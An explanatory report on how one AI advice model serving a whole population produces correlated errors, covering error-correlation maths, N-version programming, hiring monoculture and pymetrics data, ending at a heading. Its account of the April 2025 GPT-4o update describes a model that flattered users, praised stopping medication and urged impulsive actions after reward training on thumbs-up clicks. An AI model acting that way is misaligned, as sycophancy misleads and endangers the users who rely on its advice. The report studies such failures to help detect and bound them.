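# Correlated errors when one AI advice model serves a whole population: how to detect and bound them

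## What a shared error is, and why an accuracy score does not show it

An advice model is an AI model, usually the one behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, that people consult before making their own decisions. A shared error is a wrong answer that one such model gives to most of the people who ask it the same kind of question. Human advisers can share errors too, and doctors who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistakes. But a million people who ask their own relatives, doctors and bank clerks mostly hear different mistakes, and someone nearby who got better advice can often correct them. If the same million people consult one model, a single fault can reach everyone who asks about the matter within days, and a neighbour who asks the model gets the same wrong answer.

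Researchers call it a monoculture when many decisions rely on the same model, or on models with shared parts. Consumer chatbot use is fairly close to that. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 US adults, found that 44% use ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini and 6% for Anthropic's Claude. One in five adults uses a chatbot for medical advice, and one in ten for emotional support or advice.

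### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to roll out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The rollout finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, a term for models that agree with their users and praise them whatever they say. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions among the effects.

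*Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*, a BBC report by Gerken, describes responses that users posted. One person wrote on Reddit that ChatGPT had endorsed their decision to stop taking medication, telling them "I am so proud of you, and I honour your journey". Another claimed to have saved a toaster from a runaway trolley at the expense of several animals, and ChatGPT praised them for it. These are users' own accounts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, but they fit the company's description of the fault.

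The messages covered largely unrelated subjects, but in each one a user was looking for approval of something that didn't deserve it. They therefore belong to one question type, which is a group of questions that the model handles in the same way, so that it tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. A question type can include questions about medicine, business plans and ethics, so sorting test questions by subject may not reveal it.

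The sycophancy came from training. OpenAI has the model write answers, scores them with several reward signals, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April version added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes to memory and data freshness. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter first account, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

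Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions, including those on behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while the rest kept the old one. The users who tried it liked it and were more likely to come back daily, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with users who meant harm, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the user trial had gone well.

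A bigger trial would probably not have helped. A fault that appears in most conversations of a common kind will appear among a thousand users as surely as among the 500 million who used ChatGPT each week at the time. But the trial recorded whether people liked their answers, and they liked the answers that had the fault. Trial size does matter for rare types of question. If a question comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 90% chance of missing it, while in a service with a billion conversations a week it comes up 10,000 times a week.

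User complaints alerted OpenAI to a problem that it had not found in testing. It monitored feedback and early usage over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had seen enough to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the first users received the update, and the old version was back after about five.

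Five days is fast, and much of that speed came from the kind of fault it was. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) points out that the fault seemed to affect all users and made for funny or alarming posts. A flaw that affects a small share of users and doesn't make for a popular post may not get the same attention.

The withdrawal did not remove the whole problem either. The restored version dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, though less blatantly. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. Restoring an old version also doesn't help someone who has already stopped taking a medicine. Three months after the event, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) still listed as an open question whether and how OpenAI had told users about the answers they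 had received.

### Two models with the same score

The usual summary of a model's quality is its accuracy score, the share of test questions it answers correctly. A small invented example shows what this score leaves out.

Suppose two models each answer the same 100 questions ten times, giving 1,000 answers per model. The fixed-error model always gets the same five questions wrong and the other 95 right. The random-error model has a one-in-twenty chance of getting any question wrong each time. The fixed-error model gives exactly 50 wrong answers and the random-error model gives about 50, so both score about 95%. The difference appears only when somebody counts the wrong answers for each question.

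| Wrong answers out of ten | Fixed-error model: questions | Random-error model: questions (expected) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 60 |
| One | 0 | 32 |
| Two | 0 | 7 |
| Three to nine | 0 | 1 |
| All ten | 5 | practically 0 |

If a news event leads a million people to ask the same one of the hundred questions in one week, the random-error model gives about 50,000 of them a wrong answer, and the number almost always falls within about 500 of that. With the fixed-error model, there is a 95% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 5% chance that all million do. Averaged over the hundred questions, the expected number of wrong answers is 50,000 for both models, but an insurer or a health ministry would still regard them as different products.

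The ordinary ways of catching a mistake also fail when the errors are fixed. Someone who asks the random-error model three times and takes the majority answer cuts the chance of a wrong answer from 5% to about 0.7%. With the fixed-error model the chance stays at 5%, and comparing answers with a friend who uses the same model doesn't lower it. Both checks repeat the same wrong answer, and the agreement looks like confirmation.

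The error correlation, written ρ, puts a number on this. It expresses how much more likely one user is to get a wrong answer if another user has got one. If *p* is the overall error rate, and two people ask about the same randomly chosen question, then

chance that the second answer is wrong, given that the first is wrong = *p* + ρ(1 − *p*)

For the random-error model, ρ is 0 and the second person's risk stays at 5%. For the fixed-error model, ρ is 1 and the risk is 100%. At ρ = 0.5, the risk would be 52.5%. The spread of possible losses depends on both *p* and ρ, but the accuracy score determines only *p*.

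Real models fall somewhere between the two. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times. The paper used those answers to estimate how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times. The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries, but on average they would get all sixteen right for only 85.8% of families.

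The paper presents this result as a sign of unreliability, but it also gives information about correlation. If the errors had fallen at random, a model with 96% to 98% accuracy would have got all sixteen right in only 52% to 72% of families (0.96 and 0.98, each to the sixteenth power). If every error had fallen in a few families that the model always failed, the figure would have equalled the single-try score. The measured value lies between the two, so the errors cluster, though not completely, since each of the five models gave at least one right answer for every family. How far this result applies to advice is uncertain. The questions are elementary puzzles, chosen because some model had failed them, and 73% of the wrong answers in the study came from reading images. The method can still be applied to advice, since it needs only repeated tries, reworded questions and a count for each question.

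### How many people an error can reach

When OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports a collective 1.2 billion weekly users as of September 2026. Only some of what they do is taking advice, and how much depends on how advice is defined.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) defines personal guidance narrowly, as conversations in which people ask what they specifically should do in their personal lives. Requests for facts or general opinions do not count. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users, and used a classifier to sort them. About 38,000, or 6%, were requests for personal guidance. Of these, 27% were about health and wellness, 26% about careers, 12% about relationships and 11% about personal finance.

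For ChatGPT, United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts "practical guidance" at around 29% of interactions, but that category includes tutoring, which makes up roughly a tenth of all messages. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) counts people instead, and reports that more than 300 million a week ask health-related questions, including how to read a lab result or prepare for an appointment. These figures do not contradict each other, but multiplying one by another would be misleading. For example, applying Anthropic's 6% to OpenAI's 1.2 billion would treat a share of conversations as a share of people, and would assume that both companies' users behave alike.

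### Harm as a product of four factors

For a single question type, the expected harm from wrong advice over some period is

harm = exposure × error rate × uptake × damage per wrong decision

Exposure is the number of people the error could harm, or the number of conversations in which it could do harm. Uptake is the share of people who act on the advice they receive. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 300 million weekly health users, or 30,000 people, asks whether two particular medicines are safe to take together. If the model always gives the wrong answer, 75% of them act on it, and one in a hundred of those who act has a serious reaction, there will be 22,500 wrong decisions and 225 serious reactions a week. Until somebody notices the error, it will add about 3,200 wrong decisions a day. If the model were wrong 5% of the time on the same question, there would be about 11 serious reactions a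 week. All the numbers here except the 300 million and the 75% are made up.

Company usage data come closest to measuring exposure. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* covers the topics of ChatGPT messages sent from July 2024 to September 2026 on accounts that individuals manage. But a topic such as health is much broader than a question type, so finding the 30,000 people in the example would require searching the conversations. Exposure also has to be counted separately for each model, because an error in one model need not occur in another. In July 2026, for example, free ChatGPT users had GPT-5.5 Instant, while paying users had access to GPT-5.6 Sol.

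The error rate in the formula is specific to a question type, and this is where an overall score misleads most. A model that scores 95% overall can still be wrong every time on the one question that matters this week. Repeated test questions can measure the error rate for types that somebody has thought of. For other types, samples of real conversations and reports from users can help reveal errors. A cluster of similar complaints is like what drug-safety specialists call a signal, a statistical pattern that justifies investigation but does not yet prove that the product caused the harm.

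Transcripts rarely show uptake, because the conversation ends before the person decides. Anthropic acknowledges this limit and proposes follow-up interviews. Trials can show more. The 75% in the example comes from *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a randomised trial with a representative UK sample of 2,302 people. Of the participants who discussed health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% later reported following its advice. The figure is self-reported. The researchers had also prompted the model to give a combination of safe, actionable or personalised advice, so uptake of bad advice could be lower. It could also be higher if the bad advice is what the person hoped to hear. The April update suggests this, since the same fault that made the answers worse made users like them more. Error rate and uptake can rise together, and estimates that assume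 they are unrelated will then be too low.

Damage per wrong decision has the weakest data, and it need not stay constant as more people make the same mistake. One person who moves their savings on bad advice loses some money, but a hundred thousand people who leave the same bank on the same day can make it fail. Case counts are hard to interpret even for individual harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Not all of those cases happened during the five days of the April update, and some of the crises might have happened without any chatbot. Estimating how many would have happened anyway requires a comparison, for instance with a holdout group of people whom the company deliberately leaves on an older version or without the model.

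## How much correlation enlarges the possible loss

Correlation changes the spread in the number of people misled, or how far the actual number can be from the average. As with the two models above, the average is always *Np* for *N* people with an error rate of *p*.

### The variance of the number of people misled

To calculate the spread, give each user a score of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A single score has variance *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of the *N* single variances plus one covariance for each of the *N*(*N* − 1) ordered pairs of users. If ρ is the average correlation between two users, the average covariance is ρ*p*(1 − *p*), so

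variance of the number misled = *Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is the square root of this.

Suppose a million users ask one question each, and their questions fall evenly into 1,000 question types. The model is either right or wrong on a whole type, and each type has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. Two users who ask about the same type then have a correlation of 1, and two users who ask about different types have a correlation of 0. Each user shares a type with only 999 of the other 999,999, so the average ρ is about 0.001. (In the earlier comparison of two models, ρ was higher because it described two people asking the same question.)

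Even a correlation of 0.001 has a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by nearly a million. The bracket comes to about 1,000, and the standard deviation grows by a factor of about 32, the square root of that. On average 50,000 people get a wrong answer, with a standard deviation of about 6,900, compared with 218 if every user had an independent adviser with the same 5% error rate. In 95% of cases the number misled would be between about 36,500 and 63,500 with the shared model, and between about 49,600 and 50,400 with independent advisers.

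The 5% is the probability, before release, that the model will get a given type of question wrong. Once the model is in use, it is either right or wrong for everyone who asks that type. If 50 types are wrong, 50,000 people get a wrong answer this week, and another 50,000 do next week if the same mix of questions comes in. A steady error rate from week to week is therefore no evidence that ρ is low. The standard deviation of 6,900 measures variation between possible releases, and a company sees only one release at a time.

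### The effective number of independent advisers

The same formula can express correlation as a number of advisers. If *n* independent advisers each served an equal part of the population, the share of people misled would have variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. Setting this equal to the variance of the share under correlation gives

effective number of advisers = *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

In the example, the effective number is 1,000, so the million users face the same spread as 1,000 groups would if each had its own independent adviser. As *N* grows with ρ fixed, the effective number approaches 1/ρ. If the service grows from a million users to a billion over the same 1,000 types, a thousand times as many people are at risk, but the effective number stays near 1,000.

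Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, traces the expression to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where it corrects for interviewing people who resemble each other. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called the resulting upper bounds "remarkably low". Bara also tested the effect of ignoring this correction. A small language model read a memo about a fictional company up to 32 times and estimated the company's revenue each time. A 95% uncertainty range that treated the readings as independent contained the true revenue 94% of the time with one reading, but only 26% of the time with 32, because the readings shared the memo's inaccuracies and many of the model's misreadings. The reading errors correlated at 0.72, so even unlimited readings would reduce those errors only as much as about 1.4 independent ones.

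Asking models from different companies may not add much either. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters.

### Popular questions and flaws that spread

Dividing users evenly over 1,000 types is a favourable assumption. Suppose half the users ask about ten popular types, 50,000 on each, and the rest are spread evenly over the other 990. The average is still 50,000 people misled, but the standard deviation rises to 34,600 and the effective number of advisers falls to 40. When a model answers each type consistently, ρ is close to the sum of the squared shares of users on each type, so a few popular types account for most of it.

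A fault in training can also damage many types at once. Suppose the users are again divided evenly among the types, but 19 releases in 20 have a 4% chance of error on each type and one in 20 has a 24% chance. The average chance of error is still 5%, but an ordinary release misleads about 40,000 people and a faulty one about 240,000. The correlation between any two types is only 0.04, yet it reduces the effective number of advisers from 1,000 to 24, and dividing the users among more types could not raise that number above 25.

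| A million users, 50,000 misled on average | Standard deviation | Effective number of advisers | Chance of 100,000 or more misled | Chance of 200,000 or more misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent adviser for each user | 218 | 1,000,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| One model, 1,000 equally common types | 6,900 | 1,000 | practically 0 | practically 0 |
| One model, half the users on ten types | 34,600 | 40 | 8.6% | 0.1% |
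| One model, 1,000 types, occasional training fault | 44,100 | 24 | 5% | 5% |
| One model, all users on one type | 218,000 | 1 | 5% | 5% |

The standard deviation is a poor guide to the worst cases. Popular types and the occasional training fault give fairly similar standard deviations. Popular types are more likely to push the number above 100,000, but the training fault is about fifty times as likely to push it above 200,000. Anyone planning for the worst case needs to know how flaws arise together, which a single value of ρ does not show.

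Weak correlation can make an extreme outcome far more likely. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 100 million. The simulation then gives each adviser a hidden score that determines whether the adviser is right. Each score combines a random part shared by the whole panel with a private random part. When the scores correlate at 0.2, all 14 are wrong about 5 times in 10,000. At 0.5, this rises to about 150 times in 10,000.

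### Separately written programs also fail together

We get a standard deviation of 218 by assuming that private advisers make independent mistakes. That assumption is too optimistic, as software engineers found in the 1980s when they studied N-version programming. In this method, several teams write the same program separately, all the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, a few fairly reliable programs make an extremely reliable system.

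Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that condition. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all 27 versions on a million more random tests and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been run on several million tests.

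Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, only about 127 tests would have had more than one failure. Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. About half of the faults found involved two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every common fault appeared in programs from both universities.

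A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had explained how this can happen without any contact between programmers. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs that might have been written that fail on input *x*. Two programs drawn separately from that population both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Averaged over all inputs,

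chance that both fail = *p*² + variance of θ

where *p* is the average of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so independently written programs fail independently only in that case. Eckhardt and Lee compare it to tossing two coins under randomly chosen conditions. If the chance of tails is 40% for both coins under one condition and 60% under the other, each coin shows tails half the time, but both show tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

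Small differences in difficulty between inputs matter more when the permitted failure rate is lower. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's calculations, a single program fails twice in 10,000 runs, and a system that takes the majority vote of several versions may fail at most once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed under the distribution of difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee considered plausible. On inputs that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding versions makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture these effects, since the chance of versions failing together varies with the input.

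The theory also applies to advice if we replace inputs with questions and programs with advisers. When two people ask separate advisers the same randomly chosen question, ρ is the variance of θ divided by *p*(1 − *p*). Suppose that 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and that 1% of advisers get each easy question wrong and 41% get each hard one wrong. The average error rate is then 5%, and ρ is 0.30, which is at the top of the range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for the errors of human forecasters.

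In the earlier case, where a news event leads a million people to ask the same randomly chosen question, the standard deviation of the number misled is 218,000 with one model and 120,000 with these separate advisers. It would be 218 with independent advisers, but no real population has a million of them. Even on a hard question, the separate advisers mislead only 410,000 people, while the single model may mislead everyone.

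*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the theory to programs written by different methods. The covariance between the two methods' difficulties then replaces the variance of θ. If one method tends to fail where the other succeeds, the covariance is negative, and the pair fails together less often than independent programs would. This is possible in theory, but in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), Littlewood, Popov and Strigini see no way to justify assuming it in a real application.

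Their review also notes that, in the 27-program experiment, systems using the majority output of three versions were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, even though failures were not independent. The experiment is often misread on this point. Some of these trios were still worse than some single programs, so the average is a poor guide to any particular trio.

### When correlated loss is worse than equal scattered loss

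The spread in the number of people misled matters when damage rises faster than that number, most often because capacity is limited. If damage were proportional to the number of wrong decisions, a planner who cared only about the average could ignore ρ.

Suppose one in a hundred of the people misled in the example needs a hospital bed, and 600 beds are free. If errors are independent, about 500 patients need a bed, almost never more than 570, and everyone gets one. With the occasional training fault, the average is still 500, but one release in 20 leads to about 2,400 patients, and 1,800 of them find no bed. Averaged over all releases, about 90 people per release go without treatment they would have received if the errors had been independent. The same reasoning applies to banks that can pay out only so many deposits in a day and to courts that can hear only so many cases.

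Waymo's robotaxis had a capacity problem of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a power failure in San Francisco put traffic lights out of action. The cars all run the same driving system, which treats a dark signal as a four-way stop but occasionally requests a confirmation check. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals successfully that day, but the outage produced a "concentrated spike" of requests, the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Requesting confirmation is sensible for one car, but it caused harm when many cars did it at once. The power failure also affected all the cars at the same time, so a fleet running several driving systems might have had trouble too.

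In elections, which have thresholds, the direction of the errors matters as well as their number. If 50,000 voters are misled into choosing the wrong one of two parties, and chance decides the direction of each voter's error, the gains and losses nearly cancel, leaving a difference of a couple of hundred votes. If one model steers them all toward the same party, the difference is 50,000 votes.

The Dutch data protection authority tested several chatbots as voting aids before the parliamentary election of October 2025. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) reports that the chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in more than 56% of cases, and one chatbot did so in more than 80%. Other parties hardly ever appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly. Dutch News' *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025)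 gives the split as 30% for the far-right PVV and 25% for the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA. The race was close enough for skewed advice to matter, and The Jakarta Post's *Don't ask AI how to vote, says Dutch watchdog* (2025) notes that the major parties had ruled out governing with the PVV, so whichever party came second was most likely to supply the prime minister. The test did not measure how many people voted differently because of the chatbots' advice.

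Correlation can also make it less likely that the number of people misled reaches a harmful threshold. If misleading 45,000 people were enough to cause the harm, independent errors would cause it in every release, while errors correlated by the occasional training fault would cause it in roughly one release in four.

Irreversibility makes correlated errors worse when the group loses something it needs to recover. For example, a bank that fails during the one faulty release does not reopen during the other 19 of 20 releases. If the harm is only a permanent injury to each person misled, correlation doesn't change the total, because the model with the occasional training fault and the independent advisers each mislead a million people in total over the 20 releases.

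Even when advice is right, harm can result if everyone makes the same choice. Nicholas Beale, David Rand, Martin Nowak and co-workers studied this problem in banks in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). A bank that spreads its money over several assets lowers its own risk of failure, but if many banks spread their money in similar ways, they become more likely to fail together. The Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011) describes the dilemma for regulators, who may make the whole system more dangerous by making each bank safer.

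In a hypothetical example, two independent assets each have an 8% chance of losing 30% of their value and a 2% chance of losing 60%, and a bank fails if it loses at least a quarter of its holdings. If two banks each hold a different asset, each has a 10% chance of failing, and the chance that both fail is 1%. If an adviser tells both banks to split their holdings equally between the two assets, each bank's chance of failing drops to 4.6%, so the advice is good for each bank individually. But the banks now have identical holdings and always fail together, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

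Similar behaviour can also help a population. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated markets and found that prices followed true values more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. When all the models received the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the random traders. The researchers also measured how much of the models' shared variation remains no matter how many models trade.

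### One flaw can need only one repair

The calculations so far cover a fixed period with a fixed error rate. Over a longer time, a shared model can lower even the average harm, because one repair fixes a flaw for everybody. Suppose the million users return every week. Independent advisers who never learn of their mistakes would give 2.6 million wrong answers in a year. If a company found and repaired all of its model's flaws after four weeks, the model would give about 200,000.

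Waymo could make this kind of repair. Three days after the blackout, it announced that it would improve how its software handles power failures (Bloomberg, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*, 2025). By 5 January, it was rolling out updates to the whole fleet, according to Smart Cities Dive. Nobody can retrain a city's human drivers in two weeks. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update even faster. But a repair helps only the people who ask afterwards, so it does little good when most of the harm happens in one day, as in an election or a bank run.

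The company also has to find the flaw first. Suppose one misled user in 10,000 notices the error and reports it. If 50,000 people ask about a type that the model gets wrong, the chance of at least one report is 99%. If only 1,000 people ask, the chance is less than 10%.

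## When relying on one model makes a population worse off: monoculture theory

In the calculations so far, correlation changed the spread of the harm but not its average. The average can also change when people compete for the same things, because one person's choice limits what is left for the next. Most monoculture theory studies this kind of competition, usually in hiring, where two employers cannot take the same applicant.

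### Two firms and one ranking

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) asked whether a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even if it is more accurate than the judgments it replaces and nothing unusual goes wrong. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can see it. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking of the candidates or an algorithm's. The two recruiters are equally accurate and make independent errors. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available, and candidates accept any offer.

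Suppose there are three candidates. Ana is worth €200,000 a year to either firm, Ben €100,000 and Carl nothing. A recruiter knows the right order half the time and otherwise lists the three at random. The algorithm identifies the right order 53% of the time and otherwise lists them at random. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

| | Other firm uses its recruiter | Other firm uses the algorithm |
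|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | €127,100 | €126,200 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | €129,500 | €126,500 |

The algorithm is the better choice for each firm, whatever the other does. So both firms use it and average €126,500, although they would have averaged €127,100 if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. When both firms switch to the algorithm, the average value of the first hire rises from €150,000 to €153,000, but that of the second falls from about €104,200 to €100,000. When each firm uses its own recruiter and the first mistakenly chooses Carl, Ana is still available and the second recruiter has a separate chance of spotting her. When both firms use the algorithm, the second firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking that mistakenly placed Carl first.

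Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow down all the traffic. In the example, the effect occurs only if the algorithm has the right order between 52.6% and 54.2% of the time. Below that range, at least one firm does better to keep its recruiter, and above it, the better first hire outweighs the worse second one.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of recruiter accuracy, provided that two conditions hold:

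- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the candidate in first place on either list is better on average than the one in second place.
- The firm that hires second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

The proof starts with an algorithm as accurate as the recruiters and improves it until a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm does equally well with the algorithm or a recruiter. By the second condition, a firm using a recruiter does better when its competitor also uses one, because a recruiter leaves good candidates behind more often than the algorithm does. Both firms would therefore do better if both used recruiters than if both used the algorithm. A slight further improvement makes each firm strictly prefer the algorithm, but both would still do better if both used recruiters.

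The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair it puts in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when normally distributed noise is added to their values. In another standard model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a different kind of noise, a firm can do better by sharing its competitor's ranking than by using an equally accurate ranking of its own.

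The losses that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculate are mostly small. In one case with three candidates, the loss is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, the average value per hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Small losses are hard to notice because no single failure draws attention to them. The model also allows much worse cases. If a bad hire can cost more than the work is worth, the total can go from a gain to a loss.

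### How large the loss can get

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to many firms and to applicants with their own preferences. Each firm estimates applicants' values with some error and makes an offer to everyone who scores above a cutoff. Applicants then take the offer they like best. Under monoculture, every firm uses the same score for an applicant. Under polyculture, the paper's term for separate evaluation, an applicant has a different score at each firm and needs only one above the cutoff to get an offer.

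Under polyculture, when there are many firms, they hire almost only the best applicants, even if each firm's estimates are poor. Whether an applicant is hired depends on their highest score, and the highest of many noisy scores separates strong applicants from weak ones if very large errors are rare enough. A single shared score does not become more accurate as more firms use it.

Applicants, though, do better on average under monoculture. Anyone who gets an offer from one firm gets one from all of them, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. The same number of people go without a job in both systems, because the number of jobs is fixed. But some strong applicants who would almost certainly have found work under polyculture may find none under monoculture.

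Peng and Garg compare a market in which every firm must use the shared score with one in which no firm does. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, let each firm choose its source of advice. (The 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) They prove that once no firm wants to switch sources, the total value of the hires is at least half the best achievable total.

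To see why, take the candidates the firms would hire in the best arrangement. If competitors have already hired candidates worth at least half of this group's total value, the firms' actual total is at least half of the best possible. Otherwise, candidates worth more than half are still available when each firm's turn comes. The firms could have earned at least that much by switching their sources one at a time, and since none of them wants to switch, they must already earn at least that much.

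The proof assumes that a ranking is at least as likely to put the better of any two candidates first as the worse. If bias makes the right order only 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the best total value can be up to 1 + 1/(1 − δ)² times the actual total, or five times when δ = 0.5. With no limit on bias, the possible loss grows in proportion to the number of firms. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues call their result "rather reassuring", but even without bias it allows a loss of half the value.

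### The same people rejected everywhere

An average over all hires does not show whether the same applicants lose out each time. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this pattern outcome homogenization and measure it as

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

Suppose two banks each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their errors were independent, both would wrongly refuse the same 1% of applicants. If both actually wrongly refuse the same 4%, homogenization is 4%/1% = 4. A value of 1 would mean no more overlap than chance produces. For two decision-makers with the same failure rate *p* and error correlation ρ, homogenization equals 1 + ρ(1 − *p*)/*p*, so a value of 4 here means ρ = 1/3.

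The paper's component-sharing hypothesis is that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or a base model, will fail the same people more often. To test this for training data, the researchers trained models on credit records and US census records for several tasks, such as predicting from census answers whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same people's records or each learned from different people's records drawn from the same source. Models with shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Error rates were almost identical in the two arrangements, so accuracy scores would not have shown the difference, and comparing racial groups also hid most of it.

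The results for shared base models were mixed. Using photographs of celebrities, the researchers compared models built on CLIP, a general image model, with models trained from scratch. Contrary to the prediction, the models trained from scratch had the most homogeneous failures. The researchers suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training kept the others from doing so.

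For text, models built on an unchanged base model had the most homogeneous failures, as predicted. But models that kept 99.92% of the base model's parameters had failures about as homogeneous as those of models with every parameter retrained. How much models have in common is therefore a poor guide to how much their failures overlap.

### A shared hiring tool in use

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest field measurement so far. It uses records of about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, which screens applicants with online games. The company builds many different models for its clients, but they all score the same gameplay, and an applicant's results stay on file for 330 days. On average the models reject 41.8% of applications, and recruiters are unlikely to look at the rejected ones.

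Among people who applied for four positions, 10% were rejected by every model. If each position had rejected applicants independently at the average rate, the figure would have been about 3%. Among people who applied for exactly ten, 4% were rejected every time, but that is only about 20 of 522 people. For every number of applications, the researchers found that more people were rejected every time than independent decisions would produce, after allowing for how selective each position was.

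They also ran the models on a sample of applicants as if each had applied everywhere. The least successful applicant passed 52 of the 495 models, so nobody was rejected by all of them. But applicants would need to try 25 positions to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

Pooled averages also hid adverse impact in individual positions. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains that a tool can look fair overall if it often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The pooled pymetrics figures passed the usual US test for adverse impact, but about 11% of positions failed it for Black applicants.

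It is less clear how much of the overlap the shared vendor caused. The researchers compared their results with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies, where the rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. But those applications were about equally appealing by design. Real applicants differ in ability, so even separate recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones, just as independently written programs fail together on hard inputs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality. They also had no record of who was hired.

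### The case against the worry

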